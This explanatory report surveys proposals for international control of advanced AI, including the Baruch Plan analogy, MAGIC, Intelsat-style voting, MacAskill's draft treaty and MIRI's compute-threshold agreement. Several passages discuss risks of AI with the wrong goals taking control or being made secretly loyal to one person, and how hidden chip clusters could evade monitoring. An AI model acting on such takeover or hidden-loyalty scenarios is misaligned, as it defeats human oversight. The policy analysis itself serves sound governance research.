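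Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's early death, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who cared much more about the distant future. A fairer order of steps would probably not have been enough either. But the order of steps is the most useful part for AI, because even two governments that sincerely wanted an agreement would still have to decide who discloses what, and when.

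Insincere support can be useful, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that hard-headed politicians may be essential to getting a radical proposal adopted. Baruch's appointment shows the drawback of relying on such politicians. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, but Baruch, the plan's most important advocate, preferred its failure to any serious compromise.

### How secrecy and public opinion shaped the plan

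General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. It built one less than four years after he began saying so. In September 1944, the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's estimate carried more weight because people assumed he knew more secrets than his critics. Few people could challenge the estimate because it relied partly on his secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Expecting a long American monopoly made an international agreement seem less urgent.

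Secrecy also misled American military planners, who assumed in January 1946 that they would have 196 bombs for a war against the Soviet Union. The country had only about seven at the end of that year. Companies that build advanced AI could similarly mislead governments, since they know far more about their own systems than outsiders do and have commercial reasons to exaggerate or hide a lead. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that governments consult a wide range of technical experts and think carefully before extending secrecy.

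The public pushed policy both toward and away from international control. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to it before Byrnes had obtained anything from the Soviet Union in return. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies reduced support for sharing control. Opinion was also inconsistent. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, yet 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long.

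Physicists used their great prestige after the war to campaign for international control. But they also had to fight over who would run atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan. They had no good answer to the spy scandal or to Baruch's appointment. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should learn how politics works and find allies early, and that this may do more good than a little extra research.

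### Uranium compared with chips and software

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, notes that nuclear energy uses specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. The most advanced chips also come from very few places, so the comparison gives some support to controlling AI through its hardware. But controlling the current supply does not prevent a determined state from developing another. Groves claimed in December 1945 that an American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output, and the Soviet Union still had a bomb within four years.

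An inspector can learn less from a chip than from a uranium separation plant. The same chips can train a forbidden system one week and run a customer-service program the next. Proposals to verify a treaty by monitoring chips therefore need a way to determine what large groups of chips are doing as well as where they are. The nearest equivalent to the consultants' rule would forbid anyone outside an international authority from owning more than a certain number of advanced chips. Inspectors could enforce that limit without guessing anyone's intentions, but it would prevent much harmless work.

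Software differs even more from uranium. If an authority delivers 100 kilograms of uranium to a reactor and can account for only 90, it has reason to suspect theft. A thief who copies a finished AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Baruch's 12 months of warning would also shrink, because a government that seized a data centre containing a finished model could start using the model almost at once. Spreading such data centres around the world might therefore spread the danger more than balance it.

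Safe and dangerous uses would also be harder to separate for AI than for atomic technology. The consultants could name the materials a bomb required, yet they still relied too heavily on denaturing. An AI model that helps a bank find security flaws can also help a criminal find them. A claim that some technical fix would leave only the harmless uses would need much better evidence than there was for denaturing in 1946.

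### One atomic power and several AI developers

In 1946, the United States government owned all the atomic bombs and the factories that made them, so it could offer both to an international authority. Today several companies in more than one country build advanced AI, and a government that wanted to make the same offer would first have to take control of these companies or persuade them to agree. More participants would also make an agreement harder to negotiate. But two countries with similar abilities could exchange similar concessions, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not do. The Baruch Plan is therefore a closer guide to a world in which one developer is far ahead than to one in which competitors are about equal.

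Much more money is at stake in AI than was in atomic technology in 1946. Baruch wanted to leave more of the atomic industry in private hands even though atomic power stations did not yet exist. An authority that owned all advanced AI would take over a large and profitable business with customers in every country. This is one reason to limit current proposals for shared ownership to the most advanced systems.

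Military value makes AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough bombs to retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little, so rivals can accept a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. They also note that the world had seen Hiroshima before it debated the Baruch Plan, whereas the worst dangers of AI might not be demonstrated in advance.

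Some of the contrasts they drew in 2021 now look weaker. They described AI as more open than atomic research, but leading companies now keep many of their training methods secret. They also thought the interests of today's great powers were less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been, which seems less certain after several years of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

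*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has since limited the spread of nuclear weapons, gives this view some support. According to the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

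Despite its success, the treaty was unequal, because it let a few countries keep their weapons while others gave up the right to build them. According to the review, an AI agreement led by a similar "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality. There might also be no comparable stalemate during which to negotiate one. If the first country to build a superintelligence could disarm its rivals, it would have little reason to bargain with them.

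## One shared laboratory for the most advanced AI

Baruch's Atomic Development Authority would have done the most dangerous atomic work itself, so that no country had a lawful reason to do it. Similarly, some proposals for AI would have a single international laboratory build the most advanced systems and require everyone else to stop. This would end the race among developers, but the people running the laboratory would have no competitors to expose their mistakes or limit their power.

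### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described a strict version of the idea, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. They argue that inspecting a finished model would be too late, because a system could improve rapidly during training. They think someone must be able to abort a training run at the first signs of danger, and that this requires one closely watched facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else. MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported.

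MAGIC would be exclusive because member states would outlaw training runs above a set number of FLOP anywhere else, and would require the cloud companies that rent out computing power to refuse such runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that limit in about 28 hours, and 100 of them in under four months. The paper cites an estimate that probably only about 30 organisations could then assemble enough compute for a state-of-the-art model, but many more could obtain 100 chips.

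MAGIC would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computer users under the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues say that narrow systems, such as programs that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before. But because a FLOP limit counts only computation, a narrow system that exceeded it would need an exemption, and someone would have to check that the system was narrow. To make the ban last, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

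Because of its focus on safety, MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and whose abilities had known limits. It would slowly move on to more capable systems only after it had built provably safe models that matched existing ones. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs, and they don't define what would count as proof. They also expect safer designs to be slower and less profitable, so their plan works only if nobody is competing with the laboratory.

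The laboratory would need to be one of the most secure facilities on Earth, because a thief who copied its work could undo the arrangement. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison if they revealed secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. But Soviet spies learned a great deal about the project while the American public knew nothing. Strict secrecy at MAGIC could similarly keep out journalists and independent scientists but not the most capable intelligence services.

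Collective support means that any country could join and share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, from narrow systems. MAGIC could give these to every member because sharing information costs almost nothing. Later, if the laboratory built general systems that it judged safe, members could use them to automate much of their economies and would divide the profits equitably.

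"Equitably" could mean, for example, equal shares for each country or equal shares for each person. Suppose the laboratory earns $100 billion for two members, one with 10 million people and the other with 990 million. Equal shares for each country would give $5,000 a person in the small country and about $51 a person in the large one, while equal shares for each person would give everyone $100. Hausenloy and colleagues do not choose a formula, though this choice might decide which countries join.

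Wide membership also makes secrets harder to keep. The proposed solution is to let every country join the ban and share the benefits, but to admit only a carefully selected group of researchers to the most advanced work. Most members would therefore have to trust a laboratory they could not fully inspect.

The paper sets aside political feasibility, but suggests that the United States and a few other countries could first pass national bans, which might then grow into a treaty. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way to put AI under democratic oversight, with innovation going ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe and beneficial. If these two groups disagreed, which one prevailed would matter a great deal.

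### Two meanings of a "CERN for AI"

People often call a shared AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Some mean a public research centre where scientists from many countries share expensive computers while private companies continue as before. Others mean a merger in which the leading companies stop competing and move their work into one international project.

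CERN itself is much closer to the research centre. No treaty forbids anyone else to build a particle collider, but few governments want to pay for one, and nobody expects to make money from it. Several companies can already afford to train frontier AI models and hope to make large profits from them. A merged AI laboratory would therefore need a legal ban to get the exclusive position that CERN has because colliders are so expensive. A research centre without a ban could still do useful safety work, but it would not stop the race to build advanced AI and might add another competitor.

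Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the merger the "Demis plan" at a staff meeting, after Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* quotes Hassabis as telling the journalist Cleo Abram that, in his ideal world, the best scientists would collaborate on the last stages of AGI in "a kind of CERN-like effort". He thought this might take a decade or two longer, and that people would benefit in the meantime from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He was describing how he had hoped scientists would work, and the remark leaves open who would own the laboratory and whether anyone else could compete with it.

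Hassabis has also repeatedly doubted that governments would cooperate. He told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had to be international but that the world seemed to find it very difficult to agree on them. Fortune (2026) quoted him in April as saying that there should ideally be more international coordination on safety, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

In July 2026, Hassabis made a detailed proposal for a different kind of institution. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. The companies would stay separate. He wanted the body to start work within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots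 to AI’s top table, Hassabis calls for a global* (2026) reported that in private talks he compared its eventual international role with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Hassabis has therefore asked governments to create the standards body, while the CERN-like project remains an ideal he has described.

### Intelsat and the uses of unequal votes

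A shared laboratory needs the state with the strongest AI industry to join, and that state has the least to gain from sharing. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look for a solution in the history of Intelsat. The United States set up this global satellite communications network with its allies in the 1960s while keeping most of the control. They consider Intelsat a promising model for an international AGI project, but do not claim that such a project is the right policy.

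Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build the satellite network with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to found Intelsat, which would own and manage the network. Members invested money and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits, access to the technology and a chance to bid for contracts. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

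Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which Intelsat estimated from telephone traffic. By Forethought's account, this gave the United States 60.1 percent. New members could receive at most 17 percent of all votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures don't quite match, because reducing 60.1 by 17 percent gives 49.9. A starting share of 61 percent would give 50.6, which is much closer, and the United States began with a clear majority in either case.

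Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

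Unequal votes in a shared laboratory can attract both a leading country and its partners. Suppose, for example, that country A has 52 percent of the votes, and countries B, C, D and E have 18, 12, 10 and 8 percent.

| Voting rule | Support that A needs | How the others can stop A |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any two others | Any three vote against |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | None | They cannot |
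| Weighted votes, two-thirds majority | B alone, or any two of C, D and E | B and any two others vote against |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds majority, plus agreement from four of the five members | Any three others | Any two vote against |

If each member had one vote, A would have to hand its technology to a body that could overrule it, so it would probably stay out. With weighted votes and a simple majority, A could not be overruled, but the others would be paying for a project in which they had no say. A two-thirds rule for major decisions gives both sides a reason to join. The others have only 48 percent of the votes, so they cannot pass a proposal without A, but A needs some of their support to make a major decision.

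The American government had further reasons to share control of the satellites. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. The Europeans considered a rival network but lacked the technology. America's allies have a stronger position on AI in one respect, because chipmakers depend on Dutch lithography machines. But sharing AI is also more dangerous, since a powerful AI system has far more military uses than a telephone satellite.

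### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the result "Intelsat for AGI" and says many of its details are surely wrong. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its permission and under its supervision.

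The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that kept the rules, half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have no votes.

That exception could let the United States meet a two-thirds requirement by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 would make up 67.5 percent of those. MacAskill's main proposal avoids this problem by also requiring two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions. But the draft treaty at the end of his note requires only two thirds of the votes, so unless it included another safeguard, the partners might be unable to block any major decision.

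MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founding countries, so that nobody could use a model unless two thirds of those countries agreed. These measures would make a seizure harder than a legal promise alone would, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so a government that took over a working data centre might still obtain a usable copy.

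The project would also speed up AI at first. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments. He says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over its development. This is a gamble, because the faster progress comes first and the pause depends on governments choosing to stop when they stand to gain enormously by continuing.

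### Whether one project is safer than several

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, merging teams often reduced the danger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), presented as a rough research note, examines more of the consequences and reaches a much less certain conclusion. It considers a project that would combine Western developers and work closely with the American government. A laboratory that included China would affect the race between the United States and China differently.

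Merging the Western developers would probably reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. A merger would also lose some safety benefits of competition, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible.

Combining all the chips in the West might give the United States a larger lead over China in AI and more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become slower and more bureaucratic. Even with a larger lead, its leaders could find it politically difficult to pause if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

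Forethought is also unsure whether a merger would make theft more or less likely. If thieves had a 10 percent chance each year of stealing an advanced model from each of three independent projects, the chance that at least one project would lose a model that year would be about 27 percent. A single project with the same defences would therefore be much safer. It might also have better defences, because the government would help protect it, but it would be a more valuable target. If more determined attacks raised its risk above 27 percent, the merger would make theft more likely. Forethought thinks one project would probably do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to keep trying.

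Power would almost certainly become more concentrated, although nobody knows by how much. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone had secretly made its AI loyal to a particular person. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, but a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself or charge very high prices. A government could require the project to sell its services widely and accept independent checks. Forethought points out that such rules are easier to reverse than competition, because they depend on policy and not on the project's survival.

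Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. The conclusion depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then be worthwhile only if the risk of a takeover without it was above 12 percent. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent and doubts that a merger would reduce it much. Someone who thought the risk was 50 percent could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still want the merger.

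In a 2026 note, MacAskill leans the other way and tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. He expects a coalition to be less likely than a single government to become a dictatorship, because each member would fear losing power to the others and demand safeguards. He is unsure of this conclusion, partly because well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. His argument is strongest against a solely American project. It supports an international project less well if the other members depend on American data centres and have too few votes to block a decision.

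### If a major state stays outside

The Soviet Union never joined the early Intelsat and launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did Intelsat little harm. A small AI project outside the shared laboratory could do far more damage, because it might build the system that the laboratory was trying to prevent.

An outsider could also catch up if safety work slowed the laboratory down. Suppose the laboratory starts two years ahead, measured at the outsider's pace, but advances only half as fast. The outsider will catch up after four years. If export controls on chips halve the outsider's speed as well, the gap will stay the same. The laboratory can therefore work carefully and keep its lead only while its members sufficiently limit the outsider's supply of chips, or while the outsider also agrees to slow down.

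Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China would both support MAGIC from the start. The most important potential outsider would then be a member, but the two governments would have to trust each other with research that has great military value. MacAskill prefers to begin with a small group of democracies, as Intelsat did, because they could reach agreement quickly. He would invite China to buy shares later. To make Chinese membership more likely, he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though its chip factories would make it one of the most useful founders.

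Countries that stayed out of MacAskill's project but stopped training frontier models would still receive a share of the profits, limited access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused to stop would lose all trade in AI and its products. A poor country with no AI industry would probably accept this offer. China might see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a request to give up its own programme while its rival kept control of the technology. It would have more reason to accept if it were sure it would lose the race.

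### What the laboratory may do once it succeeds

MAGIC would release its results in stages, starting with discoveries from narrow systems once it had checked that they were safe to share. It would move on to general systems only if it could control them. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the economic gains members could expect, but they do not say who would decide that a system was ready for use or whether the laboratory should ever go beyond human-level AI to superintelligence.

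MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence. Its members' major decisions would include whether to release a new model, whether to transfer the technology to private companies, and what limits to place on the goals that developers give the AI. One limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The members would also promise outsiders a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, note that the first AGI might not change much if competitors soon caught up. The promises to outsiders matter most if nobody else can catch up and the members no longer need anything from those outsiders.

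The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat kept a similar promise. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent and began to move management of the system away from COMSAT. But the United States had expected its technological lead to shrink, so it had accepted less influence later in exchange for early control. If AGI made the leading state stronger every year, that state would have little reason to give up votes five years after building it. Its partners would probably get better terms by settling the permanent arrangement before AGI, while they could still refuse to supply chip-making machines or staff.

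A narrower mandate might make these later negotiations matter less. In its analysis of a single project, Forethought suggests that the project could do only the first and largest stage of training and safety tests. It would then have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project could not choose its customers or use its profits for political lobbying. But it would still have the most powerful model, and Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring the limits on its power.

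## A treaty that halts the largest training runs in MIRI's draft agreement

If a shared laboratory owned the world's most powerful AI, its members might be unable to keep the system within its limits. A treaty could avoid that problem by forbidding everyone to build such a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft of such a treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the largest training runs worldwide until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. People could keep using most existing AI.

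Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt because they think a smaller one would soon fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They mainly fear that an AI with the wrong goals would take control and kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would be unacceptable. They present the draft agreement as an example for negotiators, call its numbers best guesses, and accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

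### A council of two governments

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They could admit others later. The Council would decide by consensus, so either member could block any proposal. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking training runs and defining forbidden research. The Council would appoint its Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them at any time. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

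Other countries would have much less influence. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council alone would decide which amendments took effect. India, for example, could be bound by a new rule it had opposed, and its only remedy would be to leave. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that it reflects who leads in AI and that a body with few decision-makers can respond faster. They expect other countries to join for security and access to AI chips, or under pressure from sanctions.

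The consensus rule also lets China and the United States each block surprise inspections of suspected sites on their own territory, because these inspections need the Council's approval. Baruch had insisted in 1946 that no country should have such a veto. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both governments keep their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the Technical Body learns. Each could then detect some cheating without the other's permission, though it would have to respond outside the Council.

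### What members could still build

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for everyone outside MAGIC. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code and allow only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The treaty would ban training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and to leave some margin for better algorithms. Owners could keep running their old models, but nobody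 could give a finished model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Governments cannot recall the many models that people have already downloaded, but they might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

Separate rules cover hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The owners could remain private companies. Members could sell chips to one another under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement. The Council could also cap yearly chip production, so that no country could build up a large stock of chips and then leave the agreement.

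### How long 16 chips would take to reach the ban

The limit on clusters makes it slow to break the training ban in secret. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If 16 H100s work at 40 percent of their top speed, they perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

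Scher and colleagues assume a more capable cheat. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a skilled team might keep it at 50 percent of its top speed. The same cluster would then reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week instead of 18 days, and would reach the ban in two years. A hobbyist with 16 chips could therefore cross the monitoring threshold without much trouble, but would have to keep the chips running for years to reach the ban.

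Someone might also link many 16-chip clusters in different places over the internet. Ten such clusters could in principle finish a training run in a tenth of the time one would take. The draft forbids this and restricts research into training methods that would make such links work better.

### Why a fixed limit becomes weaker

Researchers measure the gain from better algorithms as "effective compute", the amount of computing that an older method would have needed for the same result. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would match a run 243 (3⁵) times as large today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably now exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. So within about five years, the agreement would permit models as capable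 as those from the largest runs of early 2026.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The same report cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly two to six times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same ability at different dates and found that the computing required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because it had few data points. The next table shows how many H100s would match the work of today's 16 after three years under different estimates.

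| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after five years | H100s that match today's 16 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times today's | 2 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 0.07 |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 0.02 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could within three years do more than a cluster at the limit can do now. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Together, these gains would cut the cost of a given training run about 900-fold in five years, and a machine costing about $550 could do the work of the $500,000 cluster. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

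A steady yearly rate is a simplification, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, from older networks called LSTMs to the transformers that now dominate the field. It also found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale, at only about 8 times for very small models but an estimated 3,360 times once the calculation allowed for large ones. If training runs stayed small, progress might therefore be slower than the usual estimates suggest. But a single discovery, after years without progress, could also make the limit useless with little warning.

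### Restrictions on research

To slow this erosion, the draft would restrict research as well as training, including research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. The Technical Body would decide which research to prohibit and which to permit under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal unless it also made general systems more capable.

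Even very effective restrictions would not stop the technology from improving. If they cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, effective compute under a fixed cap would still grow 2.5-fold in five years and 38-fold in twenty. The Technical Body would therefore have to keep lowering the limits during a halt that lasted decades.

Many scientists would object to a government deciding which ideas they may pursue, and Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea. But they argue that this one is unavoidable, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only computing were limited. They also think few enough people are involved for enforcement to be practical. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track their job changes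 and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

That seems plausible for teams that need large computers, but much less so for a handful of people with a new idea. Scher and colleagues concede that such groups might need only ordinary hardware. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of the field.

Their historical examples are also mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The United States restricted the export of encryption software until 1996, but strong encryption spread worldwide anyway. The nuclear rules had the advantage that a stolen idea was of little use without uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI discovery that removed the need for many chips might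 be useful on its own.

### How inspectors would find hidden chips

Members would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. Authorities could check sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and run sting operations against smugglers. Anyone who reported a hidden cluster would have legal protection and a right to asylum in another member country.

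Inspectors at the declared facilities would have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models. Training currently requires chips to exchange much more data than ordinary use does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent large-scale training while still allowing use. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see if the results matched. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

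How hard a cluster is to find depends on its size. The table below gives Scher and colleagues' estimates, which assume the faster training speeds, and extends them to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | When authorities might register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
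| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The smallest clusters would take far longer than the draft's 120-day deadline allows. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could break the ban within four months, but would need 32 years to match the largest runs of early 2026. If 10²⁴ FLOP is as far below the danger level as Scher and colleagues believe, the agreement could survive a lot of small-scale cheating.

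A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is more worrying. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1 percent of even the lower figure would be 1,000 chips. Such a cluster would need about three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which gives whistleblowers and spies a reasonable chance to find it. But the search for chips works only as long as the research restrictions do. If secret research improved algorithms threefold each year, then after five years the same cluster could match that run in about five days.

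Scher and colleagues also assumed, in August 2025, that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence. Every stronger model since then has made that assumption less safe. They acknowledge that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor what people use it for as well as what they train. The agreement will therefore have to be more intrusive the longer governments wait.

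### Aguirre's higher gate

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a looser limit on training and a limit on how fast AI systems may run. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Tegmark credits him with the Gatekeeper idea. He wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence, and to any AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence, while people keep building more limited tools.

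| | MIRI draft | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Oversight of smaller runs | Approval from 10²² FLOP | Registration from 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Limit on running models | None in FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second |
| Research | Bans on work that makes general AI more capable | No general ban |
| Main control over chips | Physical inspection | Locks and meters built into the chips |
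| Legal liability | Left to national law | Strict for the most dangerous systems |

Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and no model had reached it when he wrote. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers starting from 10²⁶ FLOP would reach his limit in less than a year and a half. Governments might find it easier to accept a limit that lets every existing product stay on sale. But if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows where the danger begins, a limit above anything yet tested offers much less protection.

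He counts the computing used to train a model more broadly than usual, including the work of other models that produced its training data, so a company could not escape the limit by training one large model and using it to teach a smaller one. The limit on running speed, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, would restrict how fast a finished AI could think and act, even if its training had been legal. MIRI's limits on training don't address the risk from that speed.

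Below these caps, Aguirre relies on the threat of legal liability. A company that built a highly autonomous, general and capable system would face strict liability and have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had been careful. Executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This gives developers a reason to build safer products before regulators have written detailed rules. But liability could not compensate anyone after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could bankrupt a company before it had paid its victims. Aguirre accepts that liability is not enough and wants a licensing system as well.

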